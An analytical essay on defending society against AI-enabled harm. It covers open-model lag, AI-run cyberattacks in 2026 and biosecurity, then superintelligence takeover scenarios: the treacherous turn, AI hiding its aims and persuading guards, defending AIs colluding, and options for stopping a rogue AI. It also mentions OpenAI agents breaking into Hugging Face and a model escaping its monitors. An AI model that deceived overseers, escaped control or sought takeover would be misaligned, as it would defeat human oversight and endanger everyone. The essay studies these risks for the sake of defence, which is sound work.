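Open models have benefits too. A hospital can run one without sending patients' data to an AI company, and no supplier can withdraw it later. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Since published models will stay in use, people need protection that doesn't depend on developers behaving well.

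### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of protection "adaptation". It reduces the expected harm from a given AI capability without changing the capability or how far it has spread. The paper compares adaptation with climate policy, where governments cut emissions but also prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

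Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a chain. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, a person uses it dangerously, the use causes initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Developers mostly act on the first two links. Everyone else can still make dangerous use harder or riskier (avoidance), stop it from succeeding (defence), or limit the damage afterwards (remedy). They use "defence" more narrowly than usual.

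Their example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends someone a deceptive message tailored to them. Suppose criminals use AI to write to every employee of an arms manufacturer, hoping that one will give away a password. To avoid the attack, the company can keep its staff's names and contact details off the internet, and the police can prosecute enough offenders to deter others. To defend itself, the company can train staff, flag suspicious emails, and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files, so that one stolen password is not enough. As a remedy, it can plant false documents among the real ones, so that a buyer of the stolen files can't be sure which are real.

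Modest measures add up when they act on different links. Suppose the company faces 100 attacks a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for a yearly loss of $10 million. If it halves the number of attacks, the success rate and the cost of each success, the loss falls to

50 × 0.05 × $500,000 = $1.25 million,

or an eighth of what it was. The company doesn't need to know which model the criminals used.

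Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples as a way to find possible measures, and make no claim about how well each would work. The best evidence that adaptation works comes from older technologies. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay on the same framework, notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving all helped. But people had been driving for most of a century by then, and AI developers release new models every few months.

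### Giving up dangerous technology, or outrunning it

The argument over whether to rely on defence is older than today's AI. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large plants, but Joy thought that knowledge alone might let a small group do mass damage with the newer technologies, some of which could copy themselves. He called for "relinquishment", which meant giving up development of the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of some of the knowledge behind them. America's decision to abandon biological weapons encouraged him.

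The history of biological weapons is the best argument against Joy's proposal to relinquish dangerous technologies. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning these weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme. A ban that only honest countries obey can leave them more exposed. Joy accepted that relinquishment would need strict verification, but AI can only be partly verified. Inspectors could watch the huge data centres that train frontier models, but they could not find every copy of a published model.

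The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He accepted narrow limits, such as a ban on nanomachines that can reproduce in the wild, but thought a general halt would require a totalitarian state and drive research underground. He wanted much more spending on defensive technology. As evidence that defence could work, he cited computer viruses, which had not ruined the internet because defenders kept finding an answer to each new one. This example is weak because people survive computer viruses. Kurzweil argued that a deadlier threat would provoke a stronger response, but that response could not help people who died before it arrived. He and Joy disagreed less than it seemed. In October 2005 they jointly criticised the publication of the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus and called for a crash programme of defences against new viruses.

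Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a middle course in November 2023. He called it "d/acc", where the d stands for "defensive" among other things. It would speed up technologies that make protection easier than attack, such as air filtration, vaccines and secure software. Bernardi and colleagues cite him when they recommend that governments encourage AI companies to build defensive systems and give people access to them.

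Many inventions help both attackers and defenders. An air filter is useless as a weapon, but a model that finds software flaws for the maintainers of Linux can also find them for a thief. Buterin's rule is therefore a poor guide to spending on AI security tools, though a good one for air filters. With AI security tools, it matters more who gets them first and how many flaws they can fix before everyone else has the same tools.

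### Who gains when both sides get stronger

The **offence-defence balance** is how much easier or harder it is to attack than to defend when both sides have the same technology. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how this balance changes when both sides invest more. They modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered flaws. In both models, growing investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

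A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attacker and defender each have the same chance p of finding any one of them, independently of each other. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one that the defender missed, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰.

The danger is greatest at intermediate values of p, because the attacker rarely finds anything when p is tiny, and the defender has already repaired almost everything when p is close to 1.

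| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker gets in, if every repair arrives in time | Attacker gets in, if one repair in five arrives too late |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% | 62% |
| 50% | 94% | 97% |
| 90% | 61% | 95% |
| 99% | 9% | 90% |

The last column shows that if a fifth of the repairs reach users too late, better searching for flaws hardly helps the defender, because the attacker finds the same flaws and some are still unrepaired.

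The defender's eventual advantage also depends on both sides improving together. A hospital that searches its systems with last year's tools while attackers use this year's doesn't get the advantage shown in the bottom rows of the table. The supply of flaws must also be limited, but programmers write new code every day and some of it is faulty. Finally, the calculation covers only an increase in the same kind of attack. An essay in War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and foreign policy, argues that the effect of a quantitative change like this is easier to foresee than that of a new form of force, because attackers and defenders discover new tactics partly by trial and error.

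Firefox seems to be still in the middle of the table, since each new generation of models has found flaws that earlier ones missed.

### How long defenders have

The **adaptation window** is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use this time to find and repair flaws before an open model gives everyone the same ability. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found in May 2026 that, on an index combining many tests, the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

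AISI measured how far two leading Chinese open models lagged behind closed models at hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. Open models released in the first nine months of 2025 had lagged by 6 to 10 months, so the lag appeared to be shrinking.

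Other estimates of the lag are similar, though not all of them confirm that it has shrunk. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, 6 to 7 months behind on hacking in October. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports a Lyptus Research study that found a lag of about 5.7 months. The study also found that the length of hacking task that models can manage has been doubling every 5.7 months. If both figures are right, a defender with the best closed model can handle tasks about twice as long as an attacker with the best open one. That lead is useful but modest, especially as the attacker's model is cheaper. One long run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with a closed model from Anthropic, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

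The average lag of open models behind closed ones may not hold after a sudden jump. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat them. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. If the usual lag of four to seven months did hold, open models would match the April gains between August and November 2026.

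According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both at turning flaws into working attacks. Z.ai thought the model dangerous enough to delay publishing its weights for two weeks, during which selected security partners could use it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary precaution with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models.

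Two weeks is very little time to repair software. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch was available to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. About 8% were still open after a year. Finding the flaw and writing the patch also take time. For two serious flaws in the programming language PHP, this took about 65 days, from mid-August to 21 October 2026. Adding 55 days gives four months, so at that pace only half of the organisations would be safe when the shortest estimate of the window ran out. People do patch widely publicised flaws faster, but most flaws never get that attention.

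### What early access has achieved

Firefox is the best documented success. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the browser in February 2026, more than all sources combined reported in any month of 2025, and that Mozilla sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of users. Mozilla then got early access to Mythos Preview. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months.

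Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives equal weight to the new model and to the engineers' progress in steering models, running them at scale and filtering out false reports. A smaller project with the same model but no such team would presumably get less from it. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". They had not yet won, since GPT-6 Cyber later found flaws in Firefox, but defenders found those flaws and could repair them, which is what leads to the better outcomes in the table.

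Few projects can repair flaws as fast as AI finds them. Volunteers and company engineers still have to check the hundreds of critical findings that OpenAI sent to the maintainers of Linux. Khaleej Times' *Websites go dark as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026) reports that the number of flaws found in all software in 2026 was on course to roughly double the previous year's record. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who studies AI, told the public to expect the constant, urgent updates that companies were already struggling with.

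Flaws in PHP, which roughly 70% of the world's websites use, tested the whole system in October. They allowed an attacker to take over some servers without a password. The security company Calif found them with GPT-5.6 Sol during an audit that OpenAI paid for, and Wiz, a Google company, found them independently weeks later. NDTV Profit's *Government Websites Go Offline In Europe After Critical PHP Flaws* reports that the flaws had been in the code for more than a decade.

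Those who found the flaws told PHP's developers privately, and everyone kept quiet while the developers prepared a fix. But according to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline*, discussion of the flaws was already spreading on internet forums when Calif accidentally published a video of a working attack. The developers released the fix early, on 21 October, but by then someone had posted code that supposedly exploited the flaws. The Paris police, the Dutch national identity service and several Dutch hospitals were among those whose websites went offline, in many cases as a precaution.

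This can count as a success. Defenders found the flaws first, and the head of the PHP Foundation said that afternoon that she had no evidence of working exploit code, although Reuters reported early signs of attacks at some companies. But public services in several countries went offline that day, and the immediate cause was a mistake by the people who had found the flaws.

A software fix can also help an attacker. Someone who compares a program before and after an update can see which lines changed, work out what was wrong with them, and attack anyone who has not yet installed the update. This used to take expertise that few people had. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview, working alone, built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches, and 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows.

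By late October, open models could do some of this. Firefox is developed in public, so a fix appears in the source code before users receive it. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits required only one click from the victim. To close this gap, Mozilla has to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them or hide what they are for. Finding more flaws will not close it. In *a year to fix security*, the developer jyn argues that across the industry, finding and repairing flaws is now feasible, and getting the repairs installed is the hard part.

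### The attacks of autumn 2026

The clearest case of a large attack run mostly by AI was a campaign to steal payment cards. Origo's *AI-támadás* (2026), a Hungarian account of research by the security company Gambit, describes how the attacker divided the work among three open-source agents. One looked for weaknesses in websites, another tried to exploit them, and a third coordinated the operation and decided for itself what to do next. Between 10 and 15 September they launched 105 waves of attacks and got into at least 27 organisations. The whole campaign planted card-stealing code on at least 119 websites, and the code sometimes restored itself after removal.

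Two companies alone lost the details of more than 600,000 valid cards. Gambit estimated that the attacker spent $12,000 to $18,000 on AI for the whole campaign, or at most about 3 cents per card. It put the average cost of examining one target at $25.46. At that price, $1 million would cover about 39,000 organisations. If only 1 in 100 had a usable flaw, the attacker would have about 390 victims.

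NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* describes an operation that probed at least 19 organisations in October, most of them in Japan. O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used cheap open models, or bought access to closed ones from illegal resellers. The flaws they exploited were not new, but they could now try to exploit them faster, more persistently and at lower cost.

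On 13 November the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source program built for testing security. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports that ARTEX lets people with very little expertise attack many organisations at once. Google's analysts found that tools of this kind "trade stealth for velocity". These tools leave traces that a defender can notice, at least for now.

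Google also announced that it had seen the first attack system to find and exploit flaws with no human involvement. Kumari reports in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* that the evidence came from a server the attacker had left exposed. Software on the server watched for updates, compared the old and new code, built an exploit and could launch it. This is strong evidence of what the attacker had built, but the evidence of what the attacker achieved is weaker because the article identifies a type of target (French media, entertainment and education websites) but no confirmed victim.

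An AI tool with wide access to a company's systems is valuable to whoever controls the computer it runs on, including an attacker. On 29 October, in the largest theft of the season, hackers took $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. The next day, The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) found no evidence that they had used AI. On 3 November, Binance reported that the hackers had used one of its own internal AI tools. According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), they infected an employee's computer through a sham recruitment process, then used the tool to take control of two engineers' machines.

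The Binance theft also shows how remedies can limit the harm from an attack. The company had caught an earlier intrusion in June and replaced the infected computer, but the hackers had already learned who worked on its digital wallets. They used this knowledge in the later stages of the attack, according to Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026). The FBI blamed North Korea, which denies involvement and has little to fear from foreign courts, so the threat of prosecution did little to prevent the theft. Afterward, Binance and others froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, 45% of the total, and the exchange covered its customers' losses.

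These attacks mostly relied on old flaws, stolen passwords and deceived employees. In October Nicholas Butts, who directs AI and cybersecurity policy at Microsoft, said that even state-backed attackers experimenting with AI were still far from the best human hackers. Familiar precautions therefore still work, but it is now worth spending $25 to attack a neglected server that nobody would once have bothered with.

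### Biological defences take longer

Unlike software, people cannot be protected from an attack by downloading a patch. This would matter less if AI gave no real help with biological weapons, but Anthropic no longer gives that assurance about its current models. Nobody has measured an adaptation window for biology like the one for hacking, and AISI warns against applying its result to other fields. Epoch AI's general figure of four months is at best a rough guide.

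Screening DNA orders is a form of avoidance. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and a careful company compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. Companies that have promised to do this account for most of the market, but an attacker needs only one company that doesn't check, or checks badly. In a test that the FBI knew about, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent the fragments.

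AI can also make the screening obsolete. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI design tools could rewrite dangerous proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. The researchers worked with suppliers on an update that caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work. Like a software patch, the update protects only the suppliers that install it. The American government's 2024 screening rules relied on the conditions of federal research grants and did not bind every supplier. In May 2025 an executive order called for them to be revised.

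If screening fails, the next defense is to detect the outbreak early. Laboratories can look for genetic material in sewage and in samples from airline passengers, and some methods read all the genetic material in a sample instead of looking only for known diseases. Suppose the number of infected people doubles every four days. A system that raises the alarm when 1 person in 10,000 is infected, instead of 1 in 100, does so between six and seven doublings earlier, which gives people nearly four more weeks to respond.

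Vaccines are the most familiar defence, but also the slowest. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within days. The first volunteer received a dose in March, but Britain did not authorise its first COVID-19 vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, until December. The process took about 11 months, which was unprecedentedly fast but still well beyond a four-month window, and manufacturing enough doses for everyone took longer still. An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only a few days, because the time went on clinical trials and manufacturing. CEPI, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut the whole process to 100 days by preparing designs, trials and factories in advance.

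Protective equipment is less glamorous and may be worth more in the first weeks, because it works against an airborne disease that nobody has identified. Suppose each infected person would infect three others, and a good respirator prevents 90% of infections in the person wearing it. The outbreak shrinks if a share c of people wear one whenever they meet others, where

3 × (1 − 0.9c) < 1,

so c must be above 74%. That is hard to achieve across a whole population, but feasible for nurses, power-station staff and lorry drivers if a government has bought the respirators beforehand. Better ventilation and air filters would lower the number needed. These measures are the biological equivalent of removing a whole class of software flaws, and they come closest to what Buterin has in mind.

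### Where defence can keep pace, and who pays for it

Defence is most likely to succeed in software that one capable organisation maintains and updates automatically, such as browsers, phones and large online services. In October many big platforms stayed online because their operators could install the PHP fix quickly. With early access to the best models, such organisations may reach the rows of the table where further progress helps them. They can mostly pay for their own defence, and they have reason to, because their customers would leave if they didn't.

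Defence is much less likely to succeed where a computer's owner has to do the repair. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, a critic of publishing dangerous models, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The evidence from 2026 supports Delangue's view for organisations like Hugging Face, which noticed OpenAI's agents itself, but Papadatos's for most others. A hospital that cannot update a scanner's software within days can still disconnect it from the internet, and it can keep backup power and paper records so that treatment continues during an intrusion. These precautions work whichever model the attacker has, but the hospital must fund them from the same budget as nurses' pay.

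Free software has a similar problem. Almost everyone depends on PHP and Linux, but few users pay their maintainers. OpenAI paid for the audit that found the PHP flaws, but governments and companies paid to take sites down and repair them. AI companies also profit from the fear of open models, as jyn notes about Anthropic. It would be reasonable to expect any company that sells a flaw-finding model to pay for the repairs as well as the search. This arrangement can't cover the publisher of a free model in another country, so taxpayers will have to pay much of the remaining cost.

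Defences against a biological attack must exist before it begins if they are to help in the first months. But hardly anyone will buy a respirator or fit an air filter against an epidemic that may never come, and a company that screens orders for synthetic DNA bears a cost that a careless competitor avoids. Governments can correct this by making screening compulsory and buying respirators and air filters themselves. This equipment would also be useful in a natural epidemic, which makes the spending easier to justify to people who doubt that AI will ever help anyone start an epidemic.

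## Defending against an AI more capable than its defenders

The defences described so far are meant to protect against human attackers who use AI, or against AI agents that people can still outthink. A **superintelligence** is an AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one. Suppose one surpassed every person and organisation at planning, hacking and persuasion, escaped its developer's control, and pursued aims nobody intended. Could anything stop it from taking control of the systems people depend on, or remove it once it had?

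No theorem settles whether defenders can protect themselves against an AI more capable than they are. The containment theorem rules out a single checker that works perfectly on every possible program, but the defenders would face one system running on particular computers.

### The case that nothing could

The pessimistic argument has five premises:

1. The system would resist. It cannot achieve its aims after somebody switches it off, so almost any aim gives it a reason to prevent that.
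2. It would foresee countermeasures, because a better planner can anticipate any plan that people devise.
3. It would hide its aims until it was safe to act on them.
4. It would need only one opening, while the defenders have to protect every computer, laboratory and official.
5. People would get no second try, because a system with enough power could block every attempt to recover control.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the third premise the "treacherous turn". He imagines an AI that aims to please its sponsor and works out that the surest way is to turn him into "a grinning idiot". If the AI already has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to defeat any attempt to stop it, it goes ahead; otherwise, it may hide the idea until it has one. A long record of good behaviour would then be very little evidence of loyalty, since an AI waiting for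 its chance would behave the same way as a loyal one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw the bleakest conclusion in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, by the RAND Corporation researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater, summarises it as the view that people have no tools that could reliably prevent the disaster. Someone can hold this view without saying how the AI would win, just as a beginner at chess can be sure of losing to the best program without knowing which move will do it. But chess players start with equal pieces, while an escaped AI would start with far fewer resources than humanity has. The comparison doesn't show how much skill it would take to overcome that handicap.

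The premise about hiding is also open to dispute. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, cites the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argued in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because keeping lies consistent soon gets complicated. If he is right, a badly made AI would give itself away while still weak. The argument is less convincing for a very capable system, which might need to lie about only a few things.

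Lack of time is a better reason to doubt that an AI would wait. otto.barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, cite the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model that expects its developer to replace it within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance. It also couldn't safely leave the job to a successor. According to *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, an early rogue AI would have to solve the alignment problem in secret to make sure that a more powerful successor shared its aims. It might decide to flee instead. For both reasons, people could see clumsy attempts before a competent one, though neither guarantees it.

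### The case that something could

However capable an AI is, it runs on chips that need electricity, cooling and repair, all of which people currently provide. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes four things that he and two RAND colleagues concluded an AI would need to wipe out humanity. It would have to acquire that objective and gain control of the necessary physical systems, such as chemical plants or missile launchers. It would also have to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without human support once society began to collapse. The team thought the attempt would fail if any of these was missing.

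Vermeer and Heitzenrater add that some limits hold for any intelligence. In their example, an AI called AIvan tries to read a message from Alice to Bob. As AIvan gains greater powers, the defenders move their keys offline, shield their equipment from radio signals and adopt stronger codes. The last resort is a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and used only once. For every possible message of that length, some key would have produced the same coded text, so AIvan could learn only the message's length from the text alone, however intelligent it became.

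AIvan would therefore target whoever holds the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is never certain to work and risks detection, and that a system can require several people to agree. If AIvan must persuade four guards and has an independent 10% chance with each, its chance of persuading all four is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. But if an argument that works on one guard works on all of them, the chance could still be 10%. The guards should therefore have different employers, different information and no common channel through which AIvan can reach them.

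*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply from a campaigner against extinction risks, supports the chain of guards but not the rest of the plan. Human attackers have already beaten many of the safeguards that RAND recommends. The Stuxnet program, for instance, sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment that had no connection to the internet. The campaigner also objects that repeated security reviews take years, which people may not have if AI improves quickly, and cites informal experiments in which Yudkowsky played an AI trying to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. He often succeeded, though some gatekeepers held out. The campaigner still sees a large advantage in protecting the world's infrastructure, because this would work against an AI from any source, including an open-weight model.

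*Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* is more broadly optimistic. It argues that if attack had the advantage, countries would be at war constantly, when in fact they are at peace most of the time, even with nuclear weapons. But nuclear peace depends on each side having cities and people that the other could destroy in return. An AI with copies in many countries might have nothing comparable to lose.

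### One opening or many steps

The two sides picture the attack differently, and each picture comes with its own arithmetic. For the pessimists, the attacker tries many openings and needs one to work. With a 0.5% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

For the optimists, the attacker has to complete a long sequence without anyone noticing. If each of 20 steps carries a 10% chance of detection, the chance of finishing unseen is

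0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

The results change a great deal with small changes in the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Attacker's chance |
|---|---|
| 200 attempts at 0.5% each, and failures cost nothing | 63% |
| The same, but each failure has a 1% chance of ending the campaign | 32% |
| The same, but each failure has a 10% chance of ending the campaign | 5% |
| 20 steps, each with a 10% chance of detection | 12% |
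| The same, but defenders act on only half of what they detect | 36% |
| 20 steps, each with a 1% chance of detection | 82% |
| 5 steps, each with a 10% chance of detection | 59% |

The pessimistic figure depends on the attacker being able to fail without consequences. A hacker who probes a million servers from a hidden address can keep trying after each failure, but an AI that tries and fails to bribe a missile officer may have revealed itself to the people best placed to shut it down. The optimistic figure depends on people acting when they detect something. After OpenAI's monitors noticed the escape of 20 September, for example, staff took more than two hours to stop the model.

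A more intelligent attacker would have an advantage in both cases. It would choose better openings and learn more from each failure. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, 20 attempts would be as likely to produce a success as 200 were before. The attacker would also leave fewer traces and find shorter routes, or move too fast to be detected in time. It could not remove every physical step, since people or machines would still have to run the power stations.

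Some of those steps might not look suspicious. In one of otto.barten and Martin's scenarios, companies and governments willingly give a useful AI control of factories, robots and military systems over several years, and the AI strikes once people depend on it. Each step would look like ordinary business, so the chance of detection might be close to zero. This seems to me the most serious weakness in the many-steps argument, because people would be taking most of the steps themselves.

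Both calculations also assume that the attempts, or the checks, are independent of one another. If all 200 attempts rely on the same supposed flaw, they succeed or fail together, and the attacker's chance could fall to as low as 0.5%. If all 20 checks share a blind spot, an attacker who passes one passes them all, and the chance could rise to as high as 90%. More than one AI might also try. If ten systems independently attempted the 20 steps, the chance that at least one finished undetected would be 73%.

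### Defence by other AI

If people cannot keep up with a superintelligence, another AI might. In *Option control*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible that only superintelligent agents could stop another superintelligence from gaining a decisive advantage. He warns that these defenders could themselves take over if they coordinated.

Someone would have to operate the defending AI and answer for it in law. otto.barten and Martin consider five possibilities.

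| Operator | What its AI could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Private security company | Protect its clients' systems | Few legal powers outside those systems |
| Police | Stop an AI that breaks the law | Only on the state's territory, and only after an offence |
| Army | Act against systems abroad | Could start a war, and usually cannot act against citizens |
| Security service | Act secretly at home or abroad | Discovery could escalate a conflict |
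| Government, with AI performing or guiding its functions | Anything the constitution allows | May need a democratic mandate of its own |

A rogue AI could break into data centres, steal money and pay people to work for it. The defending AI could not break in or steal, but it would have lawful access to money, staff and the authorities' help. An owner who wanted to recover a runaway system could give permission to stop it. But some owners might want their AI to take over, or refuse to believe that it was dangerous. The police could then act only if the AI broke a law, and it might gain power entirely through persuasion and legal purchases.

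otto.barten and Martin regard these legal limits as fairly hard to relax, partly because wide powers for a defending AI would be dangerous too. They may be too pessimistic here. In April 2021 the FBI, with a court's approval, removed malicious code from hundreds of privately owned mail servers in the United States, in many cases before the owners knew about it. Governments could settle similar powers for AI emergencies in advance, with a judge's approval and a time limit. That would not help in a country that refused to cooperate.

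Whether a defending AI can be trusted is a harder problem than the legal one. An AI able to defeat a rogue superintelligence would need a case for its trustworthiness at least as good as the one that had failed for the rogue. If developers knew how to make that case, they could have used the same methods to make the first system safe. Defence by AI is therefore most useful when a careful developer has a trustworthy system and a careless or malicious developer does not. It helps much less if nobody knows how to make such systems trustworthy.

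The defenders might also fail together if they shared the same blind spots, as an AI monitor and the model it watches can. They might side with the attacker if their hidden aims were similar to its own, or if it offered them a better deal than their operators did. Using models from several developers would reduce the risk of shared blind spots, but it would do less to prevent collusion, because systems with different aims can still make a deal.

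otto.barten and Martin propose several layers of defence, including secure software, disease surveillance, monitoring of AI systems and better advice for leaders in a crisis. They then give the main objection to their own proposal, which they call the "single domain theorem". If attackers can win in even one field that is sufficient for a takeover, success everywhere else makes no difference. This is true almost by definition. What matters is whether such a field exists, and they have only tentative judgements about that. They think attack has a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in hacking, and are unsure about persuasion.

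Commenting on the essay, Seth Herd argues that these defences would work against AI of roughly human ability but not against one that can invent and plan at a truly superhuman level. He calls them a stopgap that might provide "months to years of improved safety", which could still be valuable if people used the time well. otto.barten replies that researchers have very different systems in mind when they discuss this, and that for now people should plan for both outcomes.

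### RAND's study of extinction

In a 2025 study, Vermeer's team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, disease or changes to the climate, not whether it would try.

Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter, according to a team whose results appeared in Scientific American. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached. The AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.

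Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could leave nowhere habitable. An AI would have to get them produced without international monitors noticing. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to cause, but that the idea is not absurd. He opposes halting AI development over this risk, and recommends reducing nuclear stockpiles, restricting these gases, watching for pandemics and funding safety research.

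The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replies in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of its 9 million people, or roughly 0.01%. The group argues that an AI could take control first and cause extinction later. One commenter defends RAND, saying it deliberately studied only the means of extinction.

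The historical example is weaker than it looks, because a German army was already in the country and could occupy it. An AI would need an equivalent, such as robots or human followers. But the criticism of the study's scope is sound, because the finding that people are hard to exterminate gives little reassurance that they could keep control of their governments and infrastructure.

### Stopping an AI that has already spread

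Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, assumes that a rogue AI is spreading around the world and threatens the American government and human wellbeing. He considers three responses that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. He works out what would have to be true for each response to succeed, but he had no way to test any of them.

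The most drastic is to explode nuclear weapons in space. The electromagnetic pulse from each explosion can reach 50,000 volts per metre on the ground, which produces 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long and may destroy small components attached to it. A windowless metal building reduces the field tenfold, which would bring that down to 50 volts. Data centres may therefore survive a pulse that ruins the unprotected equipment around them. One explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take

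15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions,

with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. The cost would include much of the world's power and communications, which people would need in order to fight whatever was left of the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that this is a viable option.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but the network has no central switch. Vermeer looks at three ways to do it:

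- **Withdrawing routes.** Networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest providers withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. Many of the providers are outside the United States, and the AI might set up routes of its own.
- **Disabling the name system.** Twelve organisations run the root servers of DNS, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI could also use numerical addresses, which it would find much easier than people do.
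- **Cutting physical connections.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 existing or planned cables, as well as satellites and private links.

Any of these would disrupt banking, emergency services and industry. They would only contain the AI, so people would still have to find and remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

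The third response is to release other software against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power it needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete the rogue's copies. The hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue would have to steal computing time. But tight human control might limit the hunter too much for it to win, and loosening that control might let it become a second rogue. Vermeer considers software more likely to work than the other two responses, though highly speculative.

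He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has already spread worldwide, so prevention is essential, and that governments should plan together before a crisis. These conclusions apply to a narrow case, because he leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or bargain with the AI. He notes that local measures would probably be better whenever people know where the AI is running.

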